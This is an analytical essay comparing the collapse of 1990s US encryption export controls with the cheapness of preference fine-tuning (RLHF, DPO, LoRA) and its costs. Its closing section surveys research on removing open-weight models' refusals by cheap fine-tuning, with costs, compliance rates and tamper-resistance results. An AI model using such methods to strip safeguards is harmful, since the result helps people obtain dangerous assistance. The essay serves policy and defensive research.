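By the 1990s, as Blaze and colleagues point out, encrypting with a 128-bit key took little more computing than with a 40-bit one, and encryption was often a small part of a program's work. The IEEE notice of their report says that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, hired them to write it. The group opposed strict limits, but any programmer could check this claim by timing encryption with both key lengths.

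Strong encryption no longer cost companies or their customers more than weak encryption, so it was easy to supply. Meanwhile, weak keys were getting cheaper to break, which gave people a reason to ask for strong encryption.

Strong encryption had been cheap for years before the government relaxed its controls. PGP was free from 1991 and ran on an ordinary computer. Yet the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who sued the government over the controls, estimates that 95 percent of encrypted web connections in the late 1990s were still limited to weak, export-grade public keys. Determined people abroad could get strong encryption, but most people used what came with their browser, and browsers came from large American companies that had a lot to lose by breaking the export rules.

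Open-source software also weakened the controls. As Diffie and Landau explain, the rules were written for finished products from identifiable manufacturers, who could apply for licences and be punished for breaking them. An open-source program might instead come from programmers in many countries. If Americans published an open-source operating system without encryption, foreigners could add it far more easily than they could to a closed product. The lack of a responsible company weakened the controls more than the fact that the programs were free.

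Foreign products gave buyers another way around the controls. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. The researchers, at George Washington University and a security company, judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average.

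An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the survey, and the researchers found most of the new products by searching the web. Their count is good evidence that strong foreign products existed, but weaker evidence of how well they worked or how many people used them. The Commerce Department had reported that American encryption was superior overall. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that this finding rested on a classified survey of 28 products, with the analysis of the foreign ones blacked out in public copies.

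The relative quality of American and foreign products mattered less to sales than either side suggested. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that customers couldn't tell how strong a product's encryption was, and sometimes chose a foreign product because its label claimed stronger encryption. The German firm Brokat got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market, though encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. An American company could therefore lose an entire contract because its product lacked strong encryption.

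### Business, courts and politics

Fear of such losses was the industry's main argument. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin compare four explanations for the failure of key escrow: public knowledge of cryptography, court cases, disagreement with Congress, and the industry's warning that the policy would hold back its growth abroad. They consider the last decisive. They interviewed about a dozen of the people involved more than twenty years after the events, and acknowledge that some may have wanted to protect their reputations or those of former employers. Their conclusion is about escrow, but the same companies made much the same argument against the export controls.

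Officials may have accepted a broader version of this argument than the facts supported. In a 2024 talk, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, claimed that the huge growth of encrypted online commerce would have been impossible without strong encryption. Bernstein doubts this. Amazon's revenue grew from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were still in force. In his view, the controls limited the security of online shopping but did not stop its growth.

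The Amazon figures support him for those years, when online business clearly did not have to wait for decontrol. They can't show what would have happened if weak keys had stayed in use while breaking them kept getting cheaper. Brokat's success supports the separate claim that American suppliers were losing customers to foreign ones.

Bernstein's lawsuit also put legal pressure on the government. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function, a tool for detecting changes to data, into a method of encryption. Snuffle could not be legally exported, even though the hash function could. After trying for several years to get permission to publish it, he sued in 1995 with EFF's support. In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later found the State Department's licensing rules unconstitutional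 because they required official permission before publication, with no time limit on decisions and no review by a court. After Clinton moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department, she ruled against the new rules too.

An appeals court panel upheld her ruling in May 1999, four months before Gore's announcement. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government issued the 2000 rules before the rehearing, and it never took place. A judge dismissed the case in 2003.

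The suit therefore left no binding appeals ruling that code is speech, and Karn's defeat shows that other judges might have disagreed. The suit still gave the administration a good reason to change the rules before the Supreme Court could strike them down. The timing is consistent with this, but the SAFE bill was moving through Congress in the same months, so the effects of the suit and the bill are hard to separate. Congress probably had more influence on the date, because the administration announced its change just before the House was due to vote.

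Diffie and Landau also give weight to European anger over Echelon, a network that the United States and its English-speaking allies used to intercept communications. A report for the European Parliament in April 1999 said Echelon targeted major commercial channels, and many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on their companies. Governments with very different encryption policies now agreed that they needed to protect themselves.

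This explains Europe's decision of June 2000, and so the American concession that followed, better than it explains the rule of January 2000. Europe hadn't yet acted when Gore made his announcement, and James Woolsey, a former CIA director, didn't publish *Why We Spy on Our Allies* until March 2000. But distrust of American products began before the Echelon affair. In 1998 a presidential advisory committee reported that foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that all American encryption contained a back door. The committee partly blamed the government's own campaign for key recovery.

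Pressure also came from inside the government. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but the export controls discouraged companies from putting strong encryption in it. Diffie and Landau argue that the government could get the security it needed at an affordable price only by loosening the controls. They give no figures, so it is hard to say how much this pressure contributed to the change.

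The intelligence agencies also became less enthusiastic about the controls because they had less to gain from them. Officials had defended the controls in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and their proposals came to suit police with a court order more than spies who wanted to collect messages in bulk.

Cheap implementation was therefore probably necessary for the controls to collapse, but it was not sufficient. If strong encryption had needed a $1,000 device in every telephone, few companies would have fought to export it and volunteers could not have given it away. But despite the low cost, most users had weak encryption for most of the 1990s, because the government could still threaten the companies that supplied them. It gave up most of that power only when those companies, Congress and the courts made it too hard to keep.

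### What survived, and what the weak versions left behind

The controls collapsed only in part. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists three surviving parts of the policy: review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". Products for protecting large communication networks did not count as retail, however widely they sold. Companies complained that they couldn't always tell which customers counted as government, because many national telephone companies were partly state-owned.

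These rules fitted the NSA's interests well. Its main targets were other countries' communication systems, so it could accept strong encryption for individuals and small firms more easily than for foreign states. The settlement also lasted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

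The weak encryption lasted much longer than the rules that had required it. Web servers had needed to support deliberately weak settings to serve customers with export software. Many servers still accepted those settings fifteen years after the rules changed, because administrators rarely remove an old option that seems to do no harm. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these settings.

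Both attacks targeted the public-key step, in which a browser and a server agree on a secret key. Export versions typically limited the numbers in this step to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection, because there are faster ways to break them than trying every possible key. In 1999 a team needed 292 computers, a Cray supercomputer and about seven months to break one 512-bit key of the widely used RSA type. By 2015 anyone could break one within a day using about $100 of rented computing.

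In a FREAK attack, someone who controlled the connection, such as the operator of a public wireless network, altered the browser's opening message to request export encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit RSA key. Because of a programming error, many browsers accepted this key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic. Many servers each reused one weak key for long periods, so breaking it once could expose many connections.

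Logjam did much the same to Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key, but it exploited a flaw in the protocol rather than a programming error in the browser. The protocol did not let the browser check whether the server had really chosen export settings. Most of the vulnerable servers shared a single 512-bit prime number. After about a week of calculation on that number, researchers could break each connection in about a minute. The people at risk included Americans whose browsers and servers both supported strong encryption, even though the export rules had never been meant to cover them.

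## How preference fine-tuning works and why it became cheap

A frontier AI model is still expensive to produce, unlike strong encryption in the 1990s, but changing how a finished model behaves has become cheap. One of the main ways to do this is preference fine-tuning, which trains the model on comparisons between answers.

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two summaries than to write a good one, so comparisons are often easier to collect than examples of ideal answers.

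### The original method

In 2022 OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight model that often ignored instructions, into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps.

About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, so this was much quicker than judging one pair at a time. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of contests, connects these numbers to people's choices:

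probability that people prefer A to B = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the probability depends only on the gap between them. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices the contractors made. The model can't predict every choice, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

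In the last step the language model answered about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. PPO tried to maximise the average of this quantity:

reward − β × log( π(answer) / π_start(answer) )

π(answer) is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and π_start(answer) is the probability it gave before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its strength. The penalty is there because the reward model has only learned to judge fairly ordinary answers. Without it, the language model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because PPO alone lowered the model's scores on several standard tests.

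| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Imitating the contractors' answers | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 5.2 × 10^21 |

The two later stages together used 1.8 percent as much compute as pretraining. Yet the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the full GPT-3.

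Changing behaviour therefore cost far less than pretraining from the start. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) puts the rental price of an Nvidia A100 GPU at $1.50 an hour and its typical speed in training at 40 percent of its maximum. On those figures, GPT-3's pretraining would cost about $1.06 million in current dollars and InstructGPT's two stages about $19,000, or somewhat more because reinforcement learning uses GPUs less efficiently. But outsiders could not have repeated the work for $19,000, because OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights. They would also have needed the contractors, and engineers who could get PPO to run.

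### Training without a reward model

PPO is awkward to run. OpenAI's version needed three models besides the one being trained: a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a model to estimate future rewards. It also had to generate new answers throughout training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip most of this. They kept the same goal, reward minus a penalty for drift, and started from a known result about it. For any reward, the best possible model is

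π(answer) = π_start(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is a number, different for each prompt, that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Calculating Z means adding up a term for every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

reward = β × log( π(answer) / π_start(answer) ) + β × log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels out. What remains is a formula for training the language model directly on the comparisons, known as the DPO loss:

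loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(chosen) / π_start(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_start(rejected) ) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The two inner terms measure how much more or less likely each answer has become since training began. At the start both are zero, so σ gives 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, the bracket equals log 100, or 4.6. Multiplying by β gives 0.46, which σ turns into 61 percent, and the loss falls to 0.49.

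Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

Preference training became ordinary training on a fixed set of preference pairs. It keeps two models in memory and doesn't generate new answers during training. In the original tests on summaries, short dialogues and the tone of film reviews, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Those models had at most 6 billion weights, so the tests are weak evidence about the largest models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with much simpler code and steadier training. The hardware needs are now modest. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports experiments with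 DPO and similar methods on models of up to 8 billion weights, each run on one A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. The paper's own method ran on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes.

### Letting a model do the judging

DPO still needs comparisons, and collecting them from people is slow and expensive. Developers now often have a language model make the comparisons instead, using written criteria. Rafailov and colleagues already mention researchers who collected comparisons about safety and harmlessness this way, with people supplying only the criteria.

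*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) adapted two open-weight Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba to reason and answer in Cantonese. The team could not afford any human comparisons, so they used an AI model to judge the answers. Each Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 60,850 questions, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored every answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance, completeness and natural Cantonese. A program combined the scores with the length and language of the answer, and kept a pair only if one answer was clearly better. This left 12,204 pairs for the smaller model.

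If a person spent five minutes on each of those pairs and earned $15 an hour, the job would take about 1,000 hours and cost about $15,000. Example answers have become cheap too. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* estimates that an AI service could replace a set of 500,000 worked maths solutions for about $100.

A cheap judge applies a bad rule as consistently as a good one. Cheng and colleagues required the chosen answer in every pair to be longer than the rejected one, and gave no credit for following instructions. On a later multiple-choice test with instructions to reply with a single letter, the share of replies that did so fell from 70 percent to 10 percent. Human judges can cause similar problems. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility, and suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight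 at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately.

### Training a small set of added numbers

DPO simplifies the training, and AI judges simplify collecting the data for it. LoRA, introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), reduces the memory that training needs. They suspected that adapting a model to a new task needs only a fairly simple change to its weights, even though it has billions of them.

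A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as W. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can add B × A into W permanently, and the finished model runs as fast as the original.

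LoRA saves much less computation than one would expect from the 0.4 percent figure, because every example still has to pass through the full frozen model. On GPT-3, it made training only about 25 percent faster. Memory use fell much further, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because training stores extra numbers for each weight it may change, and LoRA changes far fewer weights. That reduces the number of 80-gigabyte GPUs needed from fifteen to five. Hu and colleagues stored one trained addition for GPT-3 in 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model.

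In their tests, LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) summarises later research from Thinking Machines, an American AI company. That research found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning if the additions cover all of the model's layers and the training data do not contain more information than the added numbers can hold. LoRA therefore works well for changing a model's style or behaviour, but not for teaching it a large new body of knowledge.

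### Better starting points and rented training

The open models that developers start from have also improved, and the choice of model can matter more than the training that follows. Cheng and colleagues used 103 chip-hours to train a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on Cantonese and Hong Kong text. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights and no such training still beat it in four of five subject areas.

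Published recipes such as Olmo 3's save even more, because other developers can skip most of the experiments. Cheng and colleagues used free training software and public datasets, then published their own models and automatic scoring tools for others to use. They had too little GPU time to test different settings after the first stage, so they relied on reasonable ones chosen in advance.

Training services remove the need to manage GPUs. A customer uploads examples, chooses a model and pays for each token processed. Together AI, a US cloud company, added DPO to its service in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Together AI enhancements make AI fine-tuning faster and easier* (2025). It has no minimum charge, according to its *Pricing* page. Thinking Machines launched a rival service, Tinker, that October. In December it opened Tinker to everyone and added Kimi K2, a model with a trillion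 weights, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Tinker offers only LoRA, which lets many customers share one copy of a large model in memory, each with their own small set of added weights.

These services are most useful for the largest models. Cheng and colleagues' larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for any one token. Tinker bases its prices on the weights in use. It charges $1.18 per million training tokens for a similar model with 35 billion weights, and $4.10 for a 27-billion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token. A team with its own hardware still has to fit every weight into memory. When the Cantonese team ran DPO on the larger model, 16 GPUs ran out of memory. The run went ahead because 32 happened to be free one day on a shared university cluster.

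### Prices up to late 2026

The table lists computing prices. The median rental prices come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, and the H100 range comes from Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. Tinker's prices come from Huynh, and Together AI's come from CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing*.

| Date | What the customer buys | Price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An hour on a GPU released in 2020–2023 (median) | $1.35 |
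| November 2026 | The same | $1.60 |
| October 2024 | An hour on a GPU released in 2024 or later (median) | $2.12 |
| November 2026 | The same | $5.45 |
| July–October 2026 | An hour on an H100, without a long contract | $2.39 to $6.88 |
| May 2026 | Together AI: LoRA on a model of up to 16 billion weights, per million tokens | $0.48 |
| Early July 2026 | Tinker: LoRA on Qwen3-8B, per million tokens | $0.40 |
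| From 17 July 2026 | The same | $0.44 |
| From 17 July 2026 | Tinker: LoRA on Kimi K2.6, per million tokens | $4.84 |

Preference fine-tuning became cheap because it now takes far fewer GPU-hours and far less human work. Computing did not get cheaper over this period. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40 percent, and attributed this to surging demand from AI companies and their customers. One provider in Spheron's list more than doubled its H100 price within ten weeks, from $1.50 to $3.19. Sarı's medians probably exaggerate the rise for the newest chips, since the mix of chips on offer changes from month to month. Even so, Tinker raised its training prices by about 10 percent in July and its text-generation prices by about half. If chips stay scarce, the price of preference fine-tuning could rise for a while.

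The price would have to rise a long way to stop anyone. A job of 50 million tokens, roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examples seen a few times each, costs $22 on Tinker with Qwen3-8B and $242 with Kimi K2.6. Huynh estimates the Qwen3-8B job would cost under $5 on a rented A100, but this assumes the GPU is never idle, and Huynh's employer, Beam, rents out GPUs and competes with Tinker. Both prices for that job are trivial for almost any organisation.

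### A worked example

The Cantonese project gives enough detail to cost one preference stage from start to finish. Take the smaller model, with 8 billion weights.

The team trained on 11,594 pairs and kept the rest for checking. The chosen answers averaged 1,999 tokens, including their reasoning, and the rejected ones averaged 728. The training pairs therefore total about 31.6 million tokens, not counting the questions.

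On top of the usual six operations per weight for each token, DPO has to run the frozen starting model over the same text, which takes about two more. So the whole job needs

8 × (8 × 10^9) × (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^18 FLOP

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, the job would take 1.4 GPU-hours.

The run actually took 14 GPU-hours. The training steps alone used about 8.4, and loading, checking and saving presumably used the rest. Padding may have slowed the steps. If the software filled out every answer with blanks to the 8,192-token limit, the work would grow sixfold, to almost exactly 8.4 GPU-hours. Slow communication between the four GPUs could also have been the cause. Either way, an estimate from tokens and weights can be ten times too low for a small team that has no time to tune its software.

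At the H100 prices in the table, 14 hours cost between $33 and $96. The other costs are larger:

| Part of the job | Quantity | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: the DPO run | 14 H100-hours | $33–$96 |
| Data: writing the candidate answers | 243,400 answers, about 290 million tokens | $175 |
| Data: scoring them with an AI judge | 243,400 judgements | $950 |
| Evaluation: one pass through the team's benchmark | 31,126 answers | $10–$40 |
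| Labour: one engineer for a week | 40 hours at an assumed $50 | $2,000 |

Generating text here costs $0.60 per million tokens, Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B since July. The scoring cost assumes that each judgement uses 1,700 input tokens, at $2 per million, and 50 output tokens, at $10 per million. Those are the prices for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026). The team actually used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which may cost more or less. The range for evaluation allows for the model's longer answers after DPO.

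Excluding the cost of the engineer, the total is about $1,200, and more than 90 percent of that goes to producing the comparisons. A developer who downloads a public set of comparisons pays only for the training run and the test, which together cost $43 to $136. By comparison, *Puro-2B* (2026) puts the cost of pretraining a model with only 2 billion weights at $6,891, even on gaming GPUs rented at low Chinese rates.

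Labour is the largest cost in the table, and it may soon fall too. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), an AI agent running on GPT-6-Astra built specialised models for analysing satellite images. Each run cost $40 to $191 in model usage, and the median run made half of its eventual progress in 0.8 hours. Although this work was not preference training, an engineer's week on the Cantonese project would involve much the same cycle of choosing settings, starting runs and reading test scores.

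### Why total spending on post-training still rises

Preference training has become cheap, but post-training as a whole has not, because developers have added a more expensive stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The long practice answers make this stage expensive, as with Olmo 3.

Reinforcement learning took 441 GPU-hours for the smaller Cantonese model, about 31 times as many as DPO, and 1,256 for the larger one, about 11 times as many. An earlier round of fine-tuning had cut the larger model's average benchmark score from 74.4 to 61.9. DPO raised it only to 64.2, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 73.2. Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference pairs alone can't improve a model's ability to solve problems that need logical reasoning. The smaller model is a partial exception, because DPO recovered half of its lost score. But that model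 had mostly stopped reasoning before it answered, which is the kind of habit DPO changes well.

Post-training has also grown relative to pretraining. In 2022, InstructGPT's post-training used 1.8 percent as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. In 2025, post-training for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about 9 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Measured in arithmetic operations, the increase is probably smaller, because GPUs do less useful arithmetic per hour when they generate text, as they do during parts of post-training.

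The figures from the Allen Institute and the Cantonese team show that reinforcement learning is expensive, but not how much OpenAI or Google spends on it. Both groups are small compared with the leading companies, which keep most of their training budgets private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains came increasingly from post-training, which suggests that the leading companies have moved in the same direction. Customer prices are also consistent with this. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists $100 for each hour of training on o4-mini, one of its older reasoning models, or $2,400 a day.

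Training a model to follow instructions as well as InstructGPT did therefore costs far less than it did in 2022, while getting the best reasoning available costs more, and the gap is growing. A control that relies on the cost of post-training may still slow down people who want the best reasoning, but it won't slow down those who only want a model that follows instructions that well.

### What small developers gain

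Low prices also help people who want to make models safer. A university or a small company can take an open base model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, which in 2022 was practical mainly for companies with their own large models and paid labellers. It can also build a separate filter. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports on classifiers trained to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. The study's rented computing cost $88.60 in total, including trial runs and follow-up experiments.

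Some safety training may even be free, if alignment can be copied from one model to another. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the weights of Alibaba's base model from those of its finished chat model, then added the difference to their own Cantonese version. This gave their model the ability to follow instructions without further training. The method assumes that the chat model's alignment carries over in the same way.

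By contrast, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) builds the desired behaviour into pretraining itself. Adding the special text does not lengthen each training step, but the developer has to pretrain the model, which took 790 GPU-hours for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 6,300 for one with 3 billion. Small developers who start from someone else's weights can't use this approach, so the safety of their models depends mostly on post-training.

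There is better evidence that such training is affordable than that it works well. InstructGPT, an encouraging early case, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that request it was no less toxic, and when asked for toxic text it produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first during training, so the model learned to do what users asked, even when the request was harmful. OpenAI expected that the same method could teach refusals but had not yet tried it. Cheap preference training can clearly change the behaviour that the comparisons reward, but it does not automatically make a model safer in other ways.

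A small developer may also fail to notice that training has damaged its model. In the supervised stage of the Cantonese project, the usual training statistics looked normal while the smaller model's average benchmark score fell by 20.5 points. The team found the drop because it tested the model after every stage. But its benchmark covers exam subjects, language and local culture, so it doesn't test whether the models still refuse what the original Qwen3 models refused. Testing that requires dangerous or borderline requests and someone able to judge the replies, which probably costs a small team more than the training does.

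## How cheaply safety training can be undone

Removing an open-weight model's refusals takes only a short training run, because the knowledge behind the refused answers is still in the weights.

### Why refusals come off easily

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, while safety training mostly changes which questions they will answer. The penalty in preference fine-tuning for drifting from the original model also helps preserve that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described fine-tuning's effect as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

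The research group FAR.AI tested this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) by measuring knowledge and willingness separately. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 models a multiple-choice test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), whose questions are harmless but whose answers people with dangerous knowledge would tend to know. They measured the probability that a model gave to each option, so a refusal could not hide its knowledge. After they fine-tuned the models to remove refusals, scores on the biology questions changed by at most one percentage point in models of five sizes.

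In a 2023 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered requests for bomb-making instructions and malware after a small amount of fine-tuning, although the researchers had not fine-tuned it on either. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the experiment, concludes that the fine-tuning revealed behaviour the model already had.

Adding safeguards is also harder than removing them. The developer has to train the model to refuse many kinds of dangerous requests, however people word them, and still help with harmless ones that look similar. Someone removing the safeguards only has to make the model more willing to comply in general, which can happen by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model only on harmless answers, the share of dangerous biology requests it complied with rose from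 0 to 86 percent.

### What it has cost

In the 2023 experiment, researchers removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20, according to Stanford HAI. Removing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, the case cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cost under $200 in computing. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) puts the cost at under $500 for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

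Kimi K2.5 has about 14 times as many weights as the Llama model, but the cost of fine-tuning stayed in the hundreds of dollars. This is partly because Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts, so the computation did not grow in proportion to the model's size. LoRA also reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning.

These figures are too few and too different to show a trend. The two larger ones are upper limits from different teams, and they exclude the skilled workers' time. The $0.20 was a customer's fee for using OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could have closed the account. Still, an ordinary person with a credit card could pay any of the three prices.

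Many people who want a model with its safeguards disabled can download one for free, because someone else has already paid for the fine-tuning and uploaded the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically for this purpose.

### Raising the price of tampering

If developers can't stop people from retraining an open-weight model, they can try to make harmful retraining expensive. Henderson and colleagues proposed this in their work on "self-destructing models". The name is misleading, because nothing gets destroyed. The aim is a model that works normally for its intended tasks but gives an attacker no head start on a harmful one. They measure the head start as

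head start = best score from the released model − best score from an untrained model

The attacker gets the same examples and the same number of attempts to find good settings in both cases. If the head start on the harmful task is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing by downloading the model. A second version of the measure fixes the score and compares how much computation each model needs to reach it, but the paper tests only the first version.

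To produce such a model, the training program repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps and checking how well the copy performs. It then adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective, while also training the model on the task it should still be able to do.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether simulating attacks during training could make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. They wanted a tiny version of BERT, an older language model, to identify people's professions from short biographies but not their gender, which stood in for a harmful use such as picking out members of a persecuted group. They had to replace every "he" and "she" with "they", since otherwise even an untrained model could learn to identify gender from ten examples. After simulated attacks of just 16 steps, the model withstood real attacks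 of up to 1,000 steps, with the attacker doing no better than with an untrained model. An older method that tried to erase the gender information without simulating attacks had no effect.

This was a good result for a very small test. The developer has to know the harmful task in advance and collect data for it, and a general-purpose model has many possible harmful uses.

Later researchers applied similar ideas to much larger models. They usually report tamper resistance in training steps, each of which updates the weights once after the model processes a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. Defences that survive longer tend to damage the model's general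 knowledge and fluency.

Some of that difference may come from the units, since 10,000 examples at 16 per step make only 625 steps. But a large 2026 comparison that did not rely on step counts found the same weakness.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had defended against tampering. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Another program rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

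Every model, including all five defended ones, exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. The search over variations probably explains much of the difference from earlier, more hopeful reports. A defence that holds against the settings its developers tried can fail against slightly different ones. A real attacker can keep trying, and at these prices can afford even 40 attempts.

The comparison is also of little help to developers choosing which models to start from. The type of model that resisted tampering better among Llama 3 models, base or post-trained, resisted it less well among Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

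### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Tamper-resistance training is meant to make knowledge that a model already has inaccessible. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from acquiring the knowledge, by removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

The filter had two stages. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and a small language model then selected which of those to remove. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as training. It took a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed everything the program had flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general ability, but much worse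 on the WMDP biology questions.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge, but after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the filtered models still fell well short of the unfiltered one. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the best post-training defences they compared it with. It also withstood ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid those defences.

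| Defence | Where researchers tested it | Further training it withstood | Who ran the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destructing model | A tiny BERT model, one blocked task | Up to 1,000 steps | Its developers |
| Post-training tamper resistance | Various language models | Several hundred steps at best | Other researchers |
| Filtered pretraining data | Models with 6.9 billion weights, biology | 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | Its developers |

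The rows aren't strictly comparable, because steps differ in size and the tests measured different things. The last column also matters, because outside tests have shown post-training defences to be weaker than reported and might do the same for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues say that different attacks would probably recover more than theirs did, and they have released their models so anyone can test this.

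Even taken at face value, 10,000 steps is a small obstacle. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, or about $185 at Sarı's median price of $5.45 per chip-hour for recent chips. They fell short, so a successful attack would cost more, though nobody knows how much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. Each extra thousand steps adds the same cost, unlike an extra bit in an encryption key, which doubles the attacker's work.

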